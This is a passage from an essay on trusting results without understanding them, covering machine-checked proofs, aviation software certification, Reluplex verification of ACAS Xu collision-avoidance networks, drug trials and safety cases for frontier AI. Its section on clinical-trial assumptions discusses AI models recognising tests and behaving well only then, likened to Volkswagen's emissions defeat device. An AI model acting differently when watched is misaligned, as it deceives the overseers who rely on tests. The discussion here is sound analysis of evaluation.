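Mathematicians routinely use theorems whose proofs they have never read, so if knowledge required understanding, they would know much less than they think they do. The classification of finite simple groups lists the building blocks of all finite symmetries. Its proof takes up thousands of pages in several hundred papers, and few people, if any, have followed all of it. Friedman's standard is respectable scepticism, but it would rule out most of this knowledge as well as machine-checked knowledge.

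A more reasonable standard is that someone knows a theorem is true if they understand what it says and have good reason to trust the check. People could then know that the Riemann hypothesis is true without any idea why. They would still need to understand the statement and, at least in outline, how the checker works, but both are small compared with the proof.

Understanding why a result holds is therefore valuable in its own right, but it also lets people do things they cannot do with the result alone. The *Nautilus* article gives the example of compressed sensing, the mathematics that lets an MRI machine build an image from far fewer measurements, which shortens scans. The people who developed it needed a deep understanding of many areas of mathematics, and they also had to think of the right question. They could not have worked out which theorems to combine just from a list of true ones.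 Chess players have a simpler reason to want understanding, since the rules forbid them to consult a program during a game.

András Juhász, an Oxford mathematician who helped use a neural network to find the knot theorem in Duede's example, sees no conflict between the two goods. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), he argues that people should preserve their ability to understand mathematics, but should not keep problems unsolved to protect a familiar way of working. He is right that a machine-checked proof doesn't stop anyone from looking for a better one. It is less certain that enough people will still want to look, and Thurston's experience with foliations is a reason to worry that they won't.

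## A collision-avoidance network for aircraft: what safety engineering demands

When a program advises an aircraft to turn, nobody can check the advice before the aircraft acts on it, whereas mathematicians can check a model's proof with Lean instead of trusting the model. Aviation authorities therefore want evidence about the program itself before it flies. In 2017 researchers supplied such evidence for a set of neural networks designed to keep drones away from other aircraft, by proving facts about the networks that testing could not have established. Their method works only for small networks. Medicines regulators approve drugs without this kind of evidence, and some people think drug approval is a better precedent for AI.

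### How aviation software gets approved

Aviation authorities in Europe and the United States generally accept software that follows a standard called DO-178C. Developers start with what the system must do and break this down into more detailed requirements, until a programmer can write code for each one. They record the links between requirements, code and tests, so that a reviewer can find the code and tests for any requirement, or the reason for any piece of code. If code serves no requirement, developers must remove it or justify keeping it.

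The standard is stricter for software that could do more harm. If a failure could cause a crash, the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. Suppose an alarm should sound when an aircraft is descending and either its landing gear or its flaps are up. Testers might start with the aircraft descending, the gear up and the flaps down, so the alarm sounds. The alarm should stop if the aircraft levels off, or if it keeps descending but the gear comes down. If the flaps then go up, the alarm should sound again. These four tests show that each of the three conditions can change the outcome.

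A neural network passes such checks too easily, because the program that runs it is a short loop of multiplications and additions, and a few inputs exercise every line. The network's behaviour depends on its weights, and no requirement corresponds to any single weight. Even in the adding network, researchers worked out what the weights did only after training had set them. The European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA, 2026) likewise warns that breaking down requirements may not fully describe a learned system, and that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process used to develop it".

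### Forty-five networks in place of a table

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It gives one of five pieces of advice: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its developers first used an optimisation method to calculate the best advice for a huge number of situations and stored the results in a table. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that the table took up more than 2 gigabytes, which was a concern for certified aircraft hardware. The developers therefore trained neural networks to replace it.

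The prototype has 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advice (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose their separation in height (nine values). Each network has 300 hidden units. It receives the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds, and gives each possible piece of advice a score. The prototype chooses the advice with the lowest score. Together, the networks take up less than 3 megabytes.

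Nobody wrote the table's entries by hand either, but a computer can check them one by one. A network can't be checked this way because it also gives advice for every distance and angle between those entries. Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, which Katz and colleagues consider too few to prove that a network has no faults. Even if all of them had gone well, this would only give 95% confidence that fewer than about two encounters in a million would go wrong, provided that real encounters resemble the simulated ones. For large passenger aircraft, regulators want crash-causing failures to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take about three billion hours without such a failure, or more than 300,000 years of flying.

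### Checking every input at once

One property Katz and colleagues checked is that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and flying towards it. They defined this situation as a distance of 1,500 to 1,800 feet, a direction within 0.06 radians (about 3.4°) of straight ahead, almost opposite headings, and speeds of at least 980 and 960 feet per second. For every input in these ranges, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score.

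Their program, Reluplex, searches for an input that breaks the property. Each hidden unit computes max(0, x), so it is either on and passes x along unchanged, or off and outputs zero. Once every unit is fixed as on or off, the network becomes a linear formula, and a standard algorithm called simplex can determine whether any input in the ranges breaks the property.

A network with two units shows how this can prove something about infinitely many inputs. Suppose that x lies between 0 and 3 and the network computes

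a = max(0, x − 1),  b = max(0, 2 − x),  output = a + b

To prove that the output never falls below 0.5, it is enough to check four cases:

- If both units are on, x is between 1 and 2 and the output is exactly 1.
- If only a is on, x is at least 2 and the output is x − 1, which is at least 1.
- If only b is on, x is at most 1 and the output is 2 − x, which is at least 1.
- Both units cannot be off, because x would have to be at most 1 and at least 2.

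With 300 units there are 2^300 cases, or about 2 × 10^90, so Reluplex has to avoid nearly all of them. It tracks the range of values each unit can receive. If x in the example could only be between 0 and 0.9, unit a would always be off, and half the cases would disappear. Reluplex also delays splitting the problem into on and off cases for a unit. It temporarily allows the unit's output to be inconsistent with its input, tries to repair the inconsistency, and splits only after five repairs. Katz and colleagues often found that after splitting on about 10% of the units, the ranges determined whether each of the others was on or off.

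The head-on property held for all 42 networks the researchers tested, and the checks took just under eight hours in total. The researchers left out three networks that cover situations in which the aircraft would stay separated in height for at least a minute. Results for nine other properties were mixed. Reluplex ran out of time while checking that one network never advises a strong turn when the aircraft are far apart in height. For another property, it found an input on which a network disagreed with the table, which the researchers said retraining would address.

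Thirty-five networks failed one requirement, but the problem turned out to be the requirement itself. It stated that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scoring advice when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. The networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice, and the researchers decided that this was acceptable. A proof can show that a network meets a requirement, but people still have to decide whether the requirement is right.

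The head-on property also covers less than its plain description suggests, because at those speeds the aircraft would meet in under a second and a turn could hardly help. Katz and colleagues did not prove that following the networks' advice prevents collisions, and left that to future work. They also used rounded arithmetic to save time, and concede that their safeguards against rounding errors do not make the results strictly certain. Even so, their results apply to the network itself and not to a simplified version of it.

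### Larger networks and vaguer requirements

Katz and colleagues proved that checking such properties is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast for every network. They showed this by translating a famously hard kind of logic puzzle into a network. Each clause of the puzzle requires at least one of three statements to be true. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a single unit is enough to compute

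y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

which is 1 if any of the statements is true and 0 if none is. Combining these clauses gives a network that can reach a certain output only if the puzzle has a solution. A fast method for verifying every network would therefore solve all such puzzles quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that this is possible.

Real networks can be much easier to verify than the worst case, as most of the ACAS Xu results show. But one property of a single network took 50 hours to prove. The follow-up paper *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) explains that this approach is limited because the number of cases can grow exponentially. GPT-2 XL has about a thousand times as many neurons as that ACAS Xu network, and its neurons have no sharp on and off states.

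Newer verification programs calculate ranges layer by layer and can prove some narrow properties of networks with millions of weights, such as that small changes to one particular image will not change its label. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends Reluplex to convolutional networks, which are often used for images, but it still cites the success with ACAS Xu nine years earlier as its evidence that the technique could work for real networks. These methods are far from proving how a language model with billions of weights will behave.

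The other obstacle is that many requirements cannot be stated exactly, and a faster computer would not change that. The ACAS Xu properties consist of ranges of distances, angles and speeds, but nobody can list the pixel values that mean "a pedestrian is ahead". Developers can verify that small changes to an image leave its label the same, but a network that labels every pedestrian a lamp post would pass this check. A requirement that a language model never help with fraud is even harder to write down, because whether a sentence helps with fraud can depend on the conversation.

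### European rules for learned systems

European regulators are drafting rules without waiting for a general method of proof. In November 2025, EASA responded to the EU's AI Act by proposing detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the specifications cover systems that assist people or work with them, and that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA published draft guidance on more advanced automation, in which a person might not be present during the operation, and on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards (EASA, 2026).

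EASA's approach connects requirements to data and tests, rather than to code as the older method does. Developers have to state the conditions in which a system will operate and show that their data represent those conditions. They also have to test the system's robustness and monitor it in service. The amount of evidence required depends on the risk and on how much people rely on the system. EASA suggests that a tool may need no approval of its own if someone fully and independently verifies its output.

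This partly supports the separate-category view, since learned components need kinds of evidence that conventional code does not. But EASA wants this evidence to feed into the usual safety assessment and insists that using AI must not lower safety expectations. Since tests alone cannot establish a failure rate of one in a billion hours, engineers would also have to limit how much depends on the learned component, for example by letting a simple conventional program overrule it.

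### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex London argued in 2019 that medicine should not require AI systems to be explainable, because it doesn't require this of its drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they are still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Structural engineers can explain why a bridge stands because they know most of the relevant causes, while doctors know far fewer of those behind a drug's effects.

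London adds that treatments based on plausible explanations have often harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer because they thought this made the cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that it didn't. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer who took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A had more cancer and more deaths than those who didn't. Researchers usually have some theory of why a drug should work, yet about nine in ten drugs that enter development are never approved.

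A randomised trial can show that a drug works without any such theory. Researchers assign the drug at random, so the two groups should differ on average only in treatment. London wants similar tests for diagnostic networks. Regulators would approve a network only for specific tasks, after comparing it with current practice, and hospitals would keep checking it. He thinks that rejecting the more accurate of two systems because nobody can explain it would leave some patients undiagnosed.

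One of London's examples is a network that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but hospitals typically sent these patients straight to intensive care, so more of them survived. He argues that the network was right about who would die under current practice and would go wrong only if someone used it to decide who needed care. This is a good reason to restrict how people use such a network, but someone has to notice the pattern before they can choose the right restriction, and that is easier with a model people can read.

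*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations of a network's output can make teams of doctors and AI systems more accurate. London could accept this if a trial confirmed it, since the trial would have tested the explanations along with the network.

### What a clinical trial assumes

A trial's results apply to patients who resemble those who took part. London acknowledges that patients in ordinary clinics often differ from trial participants, for example in age or other illnesses. Trials also miss rare harms. If none of 3,000 patients has a certain side effect, it could still affect as many as one person in 1,000, at 95% confidence. Regulators therefore keep collecting reports of side effects after they approve a drug.

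These problems are manageable for drugs because people share most of their biology and regulators approve each drug for particular conditions. The same is largely true of a network that reads scans from similar machines in similar hospitals. A general-purpose language model is different because it has no short list of approved uses, and some people deliberately search for inputs that make it fail, as researchers did with KataGo. Developers also replace their models every few months, so the results of a long trial might apply to a model that nobody uses any more.

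Another assumption is that a drug does not respond to being tested. Patients do respond, so researchers often conceal who is getting the drug, but the drug acts the same way inside and outside a trial. A language model receives text about its situation, which may reveal that it is being tested. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* reports that OpenAI wants developers to track whether their models recognise tests. If a model always behaved well when it recognised a test, 10,000 good results would be just as likely whether it misbehaved in ordinary use every day or never, so running more tests of the same kind would not help.

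Ordinary software can have this problem too. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected laboratory emissions tests and reduced pollution only during those tests. Researchers had found the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road, and others later identified the code responsible. AI developers can likewise make their tests more like real use. But if they suspect that a model still recognises the tests, they have no written code to read and must rely on what they can learn from its internal activity.

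### Arguing that a system is safe

Engineers often have to combine proofs, tests and development records, and they can do this in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The developer states an overall claim, breaks it into narrower claims, and gives evidence for each. The developer must also state the assumptions that connect the evidence to the claims.

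Engineers might argue in a safety case for the ACAS Xu networks that replacing the table with them makes collisions no more likely. This would be true if the table's advice is safe, the networks match it wherever a difference could matter, and the aircraft's computer runs the networks correctly. Simulated encounters provide evidence on whether the table's advice is safe. Reluplex can establish part of the claim that the networks match the table, and conventional tests can support the claim that the computer runs them correctly. A reviewer would also see what evidence is missing, such as a result for the property on which Reluplex ran out of time.

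*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers of the most capable AI systems should also be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, extends the idea to training by proposing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI would like this documentation to reach the standard of a safety case, but calls that an "aspirational north star". It doubts that safety cases for AI can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

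IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, adds that several senior managers would review each safety case and that any of them could veto the training run. The managers in charge of training would be accountable for the safety case, including in their performance reviews. This gives them a reason to take it seriously, but the reviewers still work for the company that wants to train the model, whereas an aircraft manufacturer has to convince an outside authority.

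After several incidents in 2026, OpenAI said the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer, according to Hürriyet Daily News (*OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*). In November 2026, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had introduced safety cases and was requiring stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

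How strong such a safety case can be depends on what the developer claims. If they claim that a model is unable to cause a certain harm, tests can provide good evidence, as long as the model performs to its full ability. If they claim that other safeguards would prevent the harm, people can test those safeguards separately from the model. It is much harder to support the claim that a model capable of causing harm wouldn't do so in untested conditions, because benchmark scores are weak evidence about unfamiliar conditions and researchers can explain only parts of what a large model does. A clearly structured safety case makes the missing evidence easier to notice, but developers still have to find it.

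OpenAI has since suggested limits on capability that depend partly on such evidence. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the company wants developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they build more powerful systems, and the first threshold would depend on whether they can reliably monitor a model. One proposed measure is perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss). Developers can forecast perplexity, but models with the same loss can differ in ability, so OpenAI is right to want other evaluations too.

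### When testing is enough

People can rely on testing when tests can measure failure rates as low as they need, the test cases resemble actual use, and the system doesn't behave differently when tested. A network that reads medical scans can meet these conditions, and London is right that nobody needs to explain how it works before using it. More tests of the same kind are not enough if one failure in a billion hours is too many, if an opponent is searching for weaknesses, or if the model may recognise the test. In these cases, a guarantee has to rest on knowledge of how the system works, or on safeguards that hold whatever the learned part does.

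People can sometimes use facts about how a system works without understanding it. Reluplex used every weight in the ACAS Xu networks, but its proofs do not explain why a network recommends a left turn rather than a right one. The networks were small enough for a computer to check the necessary cases. For a large model, someone would first have to find an explanation that shortens the proof, as Gross and colleagues did for their small transformers. Alternatively, engineers can give the learned component a job small enough for a computer to verify. The designers of ACAS Xu came close to this, although their aim was to save memory and time.
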